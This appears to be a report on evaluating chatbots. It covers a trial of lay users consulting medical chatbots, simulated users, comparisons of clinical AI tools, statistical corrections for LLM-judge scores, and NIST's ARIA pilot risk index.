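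The researchers randomly assigned the 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, to GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ (which can search the web) or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the models the full text of every scenario and asked them the same questions.

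| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using any of the three | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

According to the paper's abstract, people using chatbots did "no better than the control group". They were significantly worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it did so at most about 48% of the time. The groups didn't differ significantly in choosing a course of action. Participants overall chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

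The drop from 94.9% to under 34.5% may exaggerate the loss of accuracy. An answer counted as correct if any one of its conditions was relevant, which favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The course of action is a fairer comparison because it allows only one answer. The models alone averaged 56.3% on it, so the gap was much smaller, and for Llama 3 it wasn't significant. Since the models alone were wrong in more than 40% of cases, some participants may have chosen badly by following poor advice.

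Users' approval would also have been misleading here, because people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots for medical purposes, even though their decisions were no better.

### From symptoms to a decision

In the participants' conversations, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition 65.7% of the time, Llama 3 67.0% and Command R+ 73.2%. All three exceeded 90% when given the full text, so the conversations often lacked the information needed to identify a relevant condition.

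To find out why, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. One person given the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model could reply.

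Patients also leave things out when they see a doctor, but doctors learn to ask about them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the doctor used the referral letter and the patient's history to reach the same diagnosis that was eventually accepted.

The models also made mistakes. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a typical sign of bleeding around the brain. The advice to lie down was still wrong, because the other symptoms together can indicate meningitis, which is also an emergency.

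Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, at most about half of participants included it in their final answer (34.5% divided by the rates above). The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than if they had chosen from the suggestions at random.

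### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues also checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions. The models usually scored above the pass mark of about 60%, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

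Noise could explain some of the missing correlation, because there were only six questions on tinnitus and ten on bleeding around the brain. With six questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. But noise can't explain why the exam scores were so much higher than the users' results for naming conditions. The exam scores were higher in all 30 combinations of model and scenario.

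Simulated patients seem a better substitute because they at least have a conversation with the model. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient, gave it the scenario and told it to consult one of the three models in everyday language. Over 300 conversations, the simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Both figures were well above those for the real participants.

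The simulated patients were also poor at predicting which scenarios people would find hard. With GPT-4o, when simulated patients scored 10 percentage points higher on one scenario than on another, people chose the right action only about 3 points more often. The link was similar for Llama 3 and weaker for Command R+, and there was no link for naming conditions. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right action either every time or never, whereas people's answers varied. Running more simulations wouldn't fix this, since every simulated patient was the same model with the same instructions.

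Simulated customers have a similar problem. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared them with real people in customer-service tasks. AI agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers volunteered all the relevant information at the start and never became really frustrated. The study of deluded and distressed users described earlier also used simulated people, so its figures may not match what real users would experience.

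Researchers are trying to build better simulated users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes UserLM, a model trained on users' messages from real conversations, which writes more realistic messages than an ordinary chatbot playing a user. But realistic messages may not predict users' decisions. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) found that simulated patients for medical training could closely match actors in clinical content but differ from them in conversational style and emotional expression.

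### Newer models and real symptoms

The trial is limited because its participants weren't ill and its models date from 2024. Role-play could have affected the results in either direction. Someone with a real headache has more reason to take care and can answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover. But they may also be frightened, and they have no written description to consult. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether people using them would also do better.

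Some later studies used newer models, and some involved real patients. None of them repeats the whole trial.

The largest study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a chatbot does better when it interviews the user. It recruited users of Google's Fitbit app, and 13,917 of them discussed their own symptoms with one of five versions of a Gemini chatbot. One version behaved like an ordinary chatbot and left users to decide what to mention. The other four drew out more information by asking either standard medical questions or questions the model chose. These four were on average 27.6% more accurate than the ordinary version. The correct diagnosis was among their five suggestions 78% of the time with standard questions and 72% of the time with questions the model chose, a difference that could be due to chance.

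This suggests that developers can recover much of what users leave out. It doesn't show whether users would pick the right suggestion from the five, because the researchers scored the chatbot's list and not the users' decisions. They also relied on participants to report a doctor's diagnosis, and only 1,228 did.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested another Google system, AMIE, with 100 patients before their urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic. A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons. For the 98 patients who attended their appointments, AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis 90% of the time, and its first suggestion was correct 56% of the time.

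The 90% figure may be somewhat too high. The patients' own clinicians received AMIE's list before the appointment, so the list could have influenced the diagnoses that the researchers later checked it against. In 52 cases, no diagnostic test had confirmed the diagnosis. Clinic staff had screened out emergencies, and everyone already had an appointment, so the study couldn't test whether AMIE helps people decide where to seek care.

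Newer systems still have trouble with that decision. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on written cases, asking it to choose one of four levels of urgency for each. When only one level was right, it chose correctly for 93% of semi-urgent cases but only 48% of emergencies and 35% of cases that needed no doctor.

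The emergency figure comes from only two conditions, and an asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 answers about textbook emergencies such as stroke. Ramaswamy and colleagues think it would do no better with real users, who give less complete information. But their test made it pick a single level of urgency, so it could do better in a conversation with follow-up questions.

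Teaching people how to use a chatbot may also help. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,113 people in China. Before consulting a health chatbot, half of them saw short lessons on tasks such as starting a conversation. This half wrote and received more, and their conversations scored 2.95 for awareness of their health needs, compared with 2.34 for the other half. Everyone used the chatbot, so the trial doesn't show whether using one was better than not using one.

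Evidence about what people do after a chat is scarce. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that studies of whether people follow a chatbot's advice on symptoms relied largely on what participants said they intended to do.

### Two comparisons of tools for doctors

Test results and expert ratings sometimes agree. In June 2026, Eric Oermann of NYU Langone and colleagues published a study in Nature Medicine comparing three general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) with two tools made for doctors (OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI). The general models beat the specialised tools on an exam, on a benchmark of health conversations and in blinded ratings by clinicians.

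On an exam of 500 MedQA questions, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.

The conversations came from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 that OpenAI developed with 262 physicians, who wrote the criteria for scoring replies. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that good average scores on HealthBench can hide weak answers in emergencies, and that performance drops by a third in the worst case. On the 500 items in this comparison, GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3%, Claude 77.0%, OpenEvidence 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%.

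Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that peer reviewers objected to both benchmarks because the general models had trained on the answers. The researchers therefore added 100 questions that physicians had asked in practice. Twelve clinicians, three per answer, rated the answers for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety without knowing which system had written them. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* adds that the specialised tools did about as well on these questions as the AI summaries in Google Search.

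OpenEvidence called for a retraction, citing the contaminated benchmarks and an alleged conflict of interest. Oermann stands by the study. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who wasn't involved, told Spichak that such ratings favour general models for their greater fluency. Style raises the same concern in Chatbot Arena, though the raters in this study were clinicians.

A second comparison soon found the opposite. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 physicians to compare pairs of answers to questions from their own specialties. The main set contained 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. The table shows each system's wins minus its losses, as a percentage of its comparisons.

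| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

Each set of questions may have favoured the winner. The questions here came from OpenEvidence's users, while Oermann's came from a hospital's version of ChatGPT. OpenEvidence also ran Feng's survey, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed it.

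Feng and colleagues also used 187 questions from HealthBench, and OpenEvidence led on those too, by 14.1 points for accuracy, although it had trailed every general model on HealthBench in Oermann's study. The source of the questions therefore can't fully explain why the results differ. The two studies also used different model versions and different grading methods. A panel of three AI models graded the answers in Oermann's study, whereas physicians chose between two answers in Feng's. In Feng's study, GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one.

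Feng and colleagues also had the three general models judge the same pairs. Their verdicts mostly matched the physicians' choice of the best system but not their ordering of the rest. The models' combined verdict had an average Kendall's τ of −0.07 with the physicians' rankings.

### Good answers and good decisions

Both comparisons are compatible with the Oxford trial, even if every rating in them is right. An exam or a clinician's rating covers only the step from a written question to its answer. In the trial, much of the drop in performance came from what users left out of their descriptions and how they used the suggestions.

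The share of people who end up naming a relevant condition is roughly a product of three numbers:

$$\text{success} = m \times c \times a$$

Here $m$ is how often the model names a relevant condition when it has the full description, $c$ is the fraction of that performance that survives a conversation with a user, and $a$ is how often the user adopts the relevant suggestion. Averaged over the three models, $m$ was 0.949 and $c$ about 0.72 (68.6% divided by 94.9%). If $a$ was 0.50, the most the results allow, the product is 34%. Changing one number at a time gives:

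| Change | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| The model is perfect with a full description ($m$ = 1) | 36% |
| Conversations lose nothing ($c$ = 1) | 47% |
| Users adopt 80% of relevant suggestions ($a$ = 0.8) | 55% |

A perfect exam score would have raised the result by only about 2 percentage points. A newer model might raise it more if it asks better questions or explains its advice more clearly, but MedQA measures neither. HealthBench does test whether a model seeks missing context, but no real user answers the model's questions or acts on its advice.

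Expert ratings can't measure $a$, because a clinician can recognise the right suggestion among several, which most patients can't do. Patients may even find the answers that experts like harder to use. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), the ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more complete and accurate tended to be harder for laypeople to understand, although only five physicians and ten laypeople took part.

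The comparisons of clinical tools are more relevant to doctors, who know which details to mention and can judge the reply. But ratings of answers don't show how well a doctor will do with the tool. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2026 trial, AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but physicians working with it weren't clearly better than the AI alone.

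## Correcting an LLM judge with a small human sample

An LLM judge can read all of a chatbot's conversations, but most developers can afford to have people read only a small share. Developers can correct the judge's score by having people label a random sample of conversations, using those labels to estimate the judge's average error, and subtracting that error from the score. This makes the score much more trustworthy, but it only slightly reduces the number of human labels needed unless the judge and the people agree closely on individual conversations.

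### Agreement rates and the direction of errors

How often LLM judges agree with people depends heavily on the task. Defenders of LLM judges usually cite Zheng and colleagues, who found in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with people on more than 80% of pairs of answers, excluding ties, about as often as two people agreed with each other. Han and Kim's judges agreed poorly with Arena's users, while judges that are given the correct answer do much better.

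Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared 60 judges built from ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judge marked Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 very hard exam questions and could see the correct answers. The judges were between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers counted a verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the judges agreed on it.

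The judges differed much more in the kind of mistake they made. With a short prompt, 81% of mistakes were wrong answers marked as right, compared with 52% with a long, detailed prompt. On the 124 questions where nearly all the judges agreed, Gemini 3.7 Flash's only mistakes were marking wrong answers as right, while GPT-5.5's were all right answers marked as wrong. Reasoning effort had no visible effect.

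The direction of a judge's mistakes matters because wrong approvals and wrong rejections cancel in an average. The average is off by the share of wrong approvals minus the share of wrong rejections, so the bias cannot exceed the total error rate. At this study's average accuracy of 96.5%, the short prompt's mix of mistakes would inflate a score by about 2 percentage points, and the long prompt's mix would inflate it by about 0.2. At 80% agreement, the bias could be as large as 20 points in either direction.

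In an invented example, a developer uses an LLM judge to label 10,000 conversations by whether the chatbot's replies were acceptable. The judge labels 82% of them acceptable. The developer then draws a separate random sample of 400 conversations, which both the judge and people label.

| | People approve | People reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge approves | 276 | 60 | 336 (84%) |
| Judge rejects | 12 | 52 | 64 (16%) |
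| Total | 288 (72%) | 112 (28%) | 400 |

The judge and the human raters agree on 328 of the 400 conversations, or 82%, which is as good as the well-known figure from 2023. But the judge's approval rate is 12 points too high, because it wrongly approved 60 conversations and wrongly rejected only 12. The raw score also looks precise, because its margin of error across 10,000 verdicts is less than one point.

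Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons in which there was no real difference. For five-point ratings, uncorrected judge scores were most likely to show a false difference when common measures of agreement between the judge and people were 0.80 to 0.90, a range researchers often call "almost perfect". This is probably because random errors hide a judge's bias, whereas a very consistent judge makes even a small bias look statistically significant. For yes-or-no verdicts, a higher kappa lowered the risk, but with a strongly biased judge and a kappa of 0.81, the tests still found false differences about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

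### Subtracting the judge's average error

The simplest correction takes the judge's average over all the conversations and subtracts its average error on the ones that people labelled. Angelopoulos and colleagues named this approach prediction-powered inference in 2023. If $J$ is 1 when the judge approves a conversation and $H$ is 1 when people do, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (J_j - H_j)$$

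where $N$ is the 10,000 conversations that only the judge read and $n$ is the 400 that people read too. The average error is (60 − 12) / 400, or 12 points, so the corrected approval rate is 82% − 12% = 70%.

The correction works whatever kind of errors the judge makes, and the developer doesn't need to know what causes them. But the 400 conversations have to be a random sample of the same kind of conversation as the 10,000. If people label only conversations that users complained about, the judge's error there may be quite different from its error elsewhere.

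The estimate is uncertain for two reasons, since both the 10,000 and the 400 are samples. Its variance is

$$\frac{\text{variance of the verdicts}}{N} + \frac{\text{variance of the errors}}{n} = \frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.18 - 0.12^2}{400} \approx 0.00043$$

The judge was wrong on 72 of the 400 conversations, which gives the 0.18 in the second term. The square root of 0.00043 is 0.021, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 4 points. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 400 labels.

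Without the judge, the developer could report that people approved 72% of the sample. That estimate has a variance of 0.72 × 0.28 / 400, or about 0.00050, and a margin of error of 4.4 points. Adding the judge reduces the variance to about 85% of that 0.00050. Without it, people would need to label about 470 conversations to get the same precision.

The developer can do better by giving the judge less weight. The general form is

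$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar H_n + \lambda\,(\bar J_N - \bar J_n)$$

This starts from the human approval rate in the sample and adjusts it by the gap between the judge's approval rate on all the conversations (82%) and in the sample (84%). The gap suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly better conversations than usual, so the human rate of 72% is probably a little high too. With a weight of $\lambda = 1$, we assume that it is too high by the full 2 points and get the same 70% as before.

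The table suggests a smaller adjustment. People approved 82% of the conversations that the judge approved and 19% of those it rejected, a difference of 63 points. Each extra point of judge approval in the sample therefore corresponds to about 0.63 points of human approval. Because the larger set is also limited in size, the best weight for the adjustment is slightly lower, at 0.61. This gives an estimate of 70.8%, with a margin of 3.8 points, and reduces the variance to about 74% of what the human labels alone would give.

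### Why the saving is often small

The method is older than LLM judges. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) applied it to metrics such as ROUGE, using control variates, a standard technique for making simulations more precise. A control variate is a quantity that is correlated with the one being estimated and whose average is easy to compute. Here, the control variate is the automated score.

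If software can score an unlimited number of texts, the variance with the best weight, relative to human labels alone, is

$$1 - r^2$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the automated score and a single human label. A correlation of 0.3 saves only 9% of the labels and one of 0.5 saves 25%. To save half, the correlation must reach 0.71. In the invented example it is 0.52, so the variance can never fall below 73%. The judge has already brought it to 74%, and having it read a million more conversations would gain about one percentage point.

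Chaganty and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method can guarantee a lower variance than theirs from the same scores and labels. When they tested it on about 10,000 human judgements of news summaries and answers to web questions, it reduced the number of labels needed by only 7% to 13%.

Part of the reason was poor metrics, and part was that people disagreed about the same text. For most questions, this disagreement was about as large as the real differences in quality between texts. Even a perfect metric would therefore have a correlation of only about 0.71 with single labels, and using it would save at most half the labels.

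Asking raters better questions can raise that limit. When annotators corrected a summary and researchers measured how much the text had changed, disagreement relative to real differences was about a third as large as when annotators gave an overall score. In principle, a perfect metric could then save almost three quarters of the labels. But labeling a summary this way cost about 40 cents instead of 15, and the number of corrections a text needs isn't quite the same as its quality.

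LLM judges often correlate with human ratings better than ROUGE does, so they can save more human labels. In Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a squared correlation of 0.4 made each human label as useful as about one and a half labels without the judge. Arawjo recommends 0.4 as a minimum. Below 0.2, the judge wasn't worth using. The judge in the example falls in between, at 0.27.

Whether such a judge saves money depends on prices. By the rough figures at the start of this report, a human label costs a dollar or more and a judge's verdict costs one to five cents. Judging 10,000 conversations would cost 100 to 500 dollars and, with the best weight, replace about 140 human labels. Judging 2,000 would cost 20 to 100 dollars and replace about 115. The judge is a better value if the labels come from doctors, or if it already checks every conversation for problems.

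The saving also doesn't solve the developer's usual problem of choosing between two similar versions. If each version has its own 400 labels, the margin of error for the difference between their scores is over 5 points. To detect a difference of 2 points, people would have to label roughly 3,000 conversations per version, though fewer might be enough if both versions answered the same prompts.

### Using sensitivity and specificity

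Another correction comes from medical screening, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. It treats the judge like an imperfect test for a disease. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of good conversations that the judge approves. Specificity, $q_0$, is the share of bad ones that it rejects. If people would approve a share $\theta$ of all conversations, the judge will approve

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

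because it approves most of the good conversations and some of the bad ones. Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In the example, sensitivity is 276/288, or 96%, and specificity is 52/112, or 46%. The judge approves almost all of the good conversations, but also more than half of the bad ones. With $p$ = 82%, the estimate is 0.284 / 0.423, or about 67%.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recommend this correction for LLM judges. They first released the method in November 2025 and tested it on Chatbot Arena votes for six chatbots from 2023, including GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B. GPT-4.1 mini judged the same pairs of answers as the voters. In each of 100 trials, the researchers used a random 10% of the votes to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, then predicted each chatbot's win rate on the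 other 90%.

The correction moved the average error close to zero for all six chatbots. Its 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, so they did not understate the uncertainty, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

Lee and colleagues also asked when the human labels alone would give a better estimate than combining them with the judge. For a chatbot with a true win rate of 50%, their formula implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 85% on both before it helps, even if it labels unlimited conversations, so an agreement rate of 80% is not enough. None of the seven judges they checked was good enough on Arena, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons.

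The correction is so imprecise because it divides by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When all the estimates use the same 400 labels, they differ only in the weight $\lambda$ they give to the 2-point gap between the judge's two approval rates. The sensitivity-specificity estimate divides the gap by 0.423, which gives it a weight of 2.4 and also multiplies its noise.

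| Estimate | Weight $\lambda$ | Approval rate | Margin (points) | Variance relative to human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 72.0% | 4.4 | 1 |
| Prediction-powered | 1 | 70.0% | 4.1 | 0.85 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned weight | 0.61 | 70.8% | 3.8 | 0.74 |
| Sensitivity-specificity | 2.4 | 67.3% | about 8 | about 3 |

The developer in this example would do much better to throw the judge's verdicts away than to use them with the sensitivity-specificity correction.

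This holds beyond the example. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples the prediction-powered estimate has lower variance than the sensitivity-specificity estimate unless the judge is perfect. With yes-or-no labels and the best weight, the prediction-powered estimate is as precise as any standard method can be. Both results assume that the human labels are a random sample of the data under study.

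They also tried the methods on newer Arena votes, which compared Claude Opus 4 with three other chatbots. Each comparison had 414 to 494 votes, and the researchers used 10% of them as labels. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with a tuned weight, 35 to 44 points with the plain prediction-powered estimate, and 76 to 96 points with sensitivity and specificity. An interval 96 points wide gives almost no information, since a win rate can only be between 0% and 100%.

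Even the best of these corrections seems to have gained nothing over the 41 to 49 human votes alone, which by the usual formula would have given intervals of about 24 to 26 points. The two judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2, agreed too little with the voters for the corrections to help. But using the judges without correction was worse, because in three of the six combinations of judge and opponent, the interval missed the true win rate every time.

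### Reusing labels for a new chatbot

The case for correcting with sensitivity and specificity is stronger when the human labels are old. Developers may label one set of conversations and reuse it for months while the chatbot changes. Suppose a new version is much worse than the one in the example, and people would approve only 50% of its conversations. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it will approve about 75%. Subtracting the old average error of 12 points gives 63%, which is far too high, while the sensitivity-specificity formula gives the correct 50%.

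The previously measured error no longer applies because the judge errs mostly on bad conversations, and the new version has more of them. In simulations where the labelled conversations were better or worse than those under test, Lee and colleagues confirmed that the prediction-powered estimate became biased, while their own estimate did not.

Their result depends on the judge having the same sensitivity and specificity for both versions. This assumption can easily fail, for instance if the new version writes long, confident answers that the judge favors. Suppose that the judge's specificity drops from 46% to 36% on the new version. Its approval rate then rises by 5 points, but the corrected estimate rises by 12, to 62%, because the division that corrects for the judge's known errors also magnifies any change in them.

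Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go wrong. Two LLM judges marked answers from Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Because the questions have known answers, Fiedler could compare each estimate with the true difference in accuracy. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

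| Estimate | Biology, Mistral Large as judge | Biology, Gemma 4 31B as judge | Maths, Mistral Large as judge | Maths, Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge | −12.7 | −11.5 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Sensitivity-specificity, shared labels | −33.0 | −21.8 | −8.9 | −5.7 |
| Sensitivity-specificity, separate labels | −0.2 | −6.6 | −3.7 | −0.8 |
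| Prediction-powered, tuned weight, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 | −0.9 | −0.8 |

Gemma was better than Qwen at biology, but both LLM judges scored it well below Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of human labels made this error about two or three times as large, and the 95% intervals excluded zero. The judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. With Mistral Large as the judge, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for Gemma, which is close to guessing, and 0.38 for Qwen.

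Using separate labels for each model removed the confident error, but with Mistral Large as the judge, the sensitivity-specificity interval ran from −64 to +53 points. The prediction-powered estimate correctly showed which model was ahead but made its lead about three times too large.

Fiedler recommends checking whether the judge is equally good on each model before sharing labels. This check would have revealed the problem in biology. But in maths, the difference between the models was small enough that it could have been due to chance, and the shared labels still produced a confident false result. The check also requires human labels for every model, which removes much of the saving from sharing.

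Judges may be more even-handed with ordinary conversations than with these exam questions, but one of Han and Kim's judges favoured Anthropic's chatbots far more than Arena's voters did.

The 2026 papers disagree about which method to prefer mainly because they make different assumptions about the labels. If a developer can label a fresh random sample for each chatbot, the prediction-powered estimate with a tuned weight is the better choice. Correcting with the judge's sensitivity and specificity makes sense when the developer can't get fresh labels and the judge is accurate, but it relies on an assumption that the developer can't check with old labels.

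### When there are very few labels

The correction becomes unreliable when there are few human labels. Arawjo advises at least 30 for each chatbot or version and won't calculate anything from fewer than 15. The labels also can't be ones the developer used to improve the judge's prompt, because a judge adjusted to fit those conversations will make fewer errors on them than on others, and the correction will be too small.

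Perfect agreement in a small sample can be misleading. If a judge matches people on all 30 labelled conversations, the formula has no error to subtract, so the result is the same as if the judge were perfect. But a judge that is wrong 5% of the time would still match people on all 30 about 21% of the time. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary errors to the sample, one in each direction, so that the margin of error reflects this uncertainty.

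A few human labels can still change a conclusion. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, a student adds plain-writing instructions to a tool that gives feedback on practice job interviews, and a judge scores the feedback out of 25 for 60 interviews. The data are artificial. The true improvement is 1.5 points, and the judge rewards length. The raw scores drop by 0.08 points, which looks like no effect. Correcting them with 15 human labels for each version gives a gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The judge's agreement with the labels was 0.83, so an agreement check alone would not have revealed the error.

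In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) get more out of small samples by accepting a slight bias in their estimate of how often a chatbot fails, for example by giving an unsafe answer. They first use the human labels to work out plausible ranges for how often the judge catches real failures and how often it raises false alarms. They then look for the failure rate that best explains all the human and judge labels while keeping both of the judge's rates within those ranges. This prevents a few unlucky labels from making the judge look implausibly good or bad.

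On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method reduced the mean squared error, which combines variance and bias, by up to about 9% compared with the tuned prediction-powered estimate and similar methods. That is like having about 440 labels instead of 400. Grouping the data by the judge's confidence and correcting each group separately reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best competing method. The gains were largest with the fewest labels. But the estimate is biased if the ranges are wrong, and the theory covers only a simplified version of the method.

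### When the human labels are wrong

These methods all treat the human labels as the truth. If the raters share a mistake, the correction carries it into the final score, however many labels there are. The 4-point margin in the example covers random variation in which conversations were sampled, but not the possibility that the raters were wrong.

Written references can also be wrong. One question in Chaganty and colleagues' data was when in pregnancy a woman can feel the fetus move, and the reference answer was "37 to 41 weeks", which is roughly when babies are born. Two systems gave the same answer and got a perfect ROUGE score. Human annotators caught the mistake, and they judged only 73.5% of the reference answers to be correct. Labels from people who check the source can therefore correct a metric that relies on bad references, but only because those people are right where the references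 are wrong.

Raters often can't catch mistakes. Readers in Wen and colleagues' experiments accepted most of the wrong answers that a persuasive model argued for. If such readers had labelled the 400 conversations, the correction would have made an accurate judge's score worse by adjusting it to match their labels.

The choice of raters can matter far more than the choice of formula. In the example, the four estimates are within 5 points of each other, while replacing ordinary raters with Google's safety experts changed a violation rate by 26 points. The same arithmetic could correct lay ratings instead of the judge's, using a smaller sample of expert ratings, but someone must first decide that the experts' opinion is the one to estimate.

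Expert labels can also be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. In the Oxford trial of medical chatbots, even perfect ratings of the replies would not have shown how people used those replies.

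## The NIST pilot: turning many scores into one

Even after correcting an LLM judge's score, most developers have several scores to weigh in a single decision. In a pilot evaluation of chatbots, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops measurement methods, combined results from scripted tests, deliberate attacks and ordinary use into one risk index. One meal-planning chatbot scored 6.30 out of 10, where higher means riskier. Another reasonable way of combining the same results would have given it 4.16.

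### Seven applications and three scenarios

NIST's programme is called ARIA, short for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, ARIA 0.1, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Each application took on one or more of three scenarios. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, explain that every scenario is a harmless stand-in for a more serious risk:

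- **TV Spoilers:** The chatbot discusses a series without revealing anything after a given episode. This stands in for guarding dangerous information.
- **Meal Planner:** The chatbot suggests food that fits a person's diet. This stands in for serving some groups of people worse than others.
- **Pathfinder:** The chatbot plans a trip. This stands in for stating false information confidently.

Using harmless stand-ins for dangerous information makes the tests safe and easy to repeat, but a chatbot that withholds TV spoilers won't necessarily withhold instructions for a weapon.

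NIST tested the applications at three levels. In model testing, an engineer typically ran a script of fixed prompts: three for TV Spoilers, eight for Meal Planner and five for Pathfinder. One prompt was a request for hamburgers and hot dogs for someone with coeliac disease, and another was a request for them "the more raw, the better". In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it for a purpose of their own, such as planning a trip.

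Red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires afterwards, and trained annotators labelled 508 dialogues from all three levels. People, not software, graded the replies and provided every score in the published indices, even though the fixed prompts resemble an automated benchmark.

### Violations in both directions

As in a two-sided safety test, a chatbot breaks NIST's rules for a scenario if it withholds permitted content or releases prohibited content. For example, if a user has watched four seasons of a series, the chatbot breaks the rules by refusing to discuss the first season or by revealing the ending. Red teamers could therefore also succeed by getting the chatbot to withhold harmless information, such as which other shows the main actors had been in.

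But NIST combines violations and false refusals in one violation score instead of reporting a rate for each, so a developer can't tell from a high score whether the chatbot should be stricter or more forthcoming.

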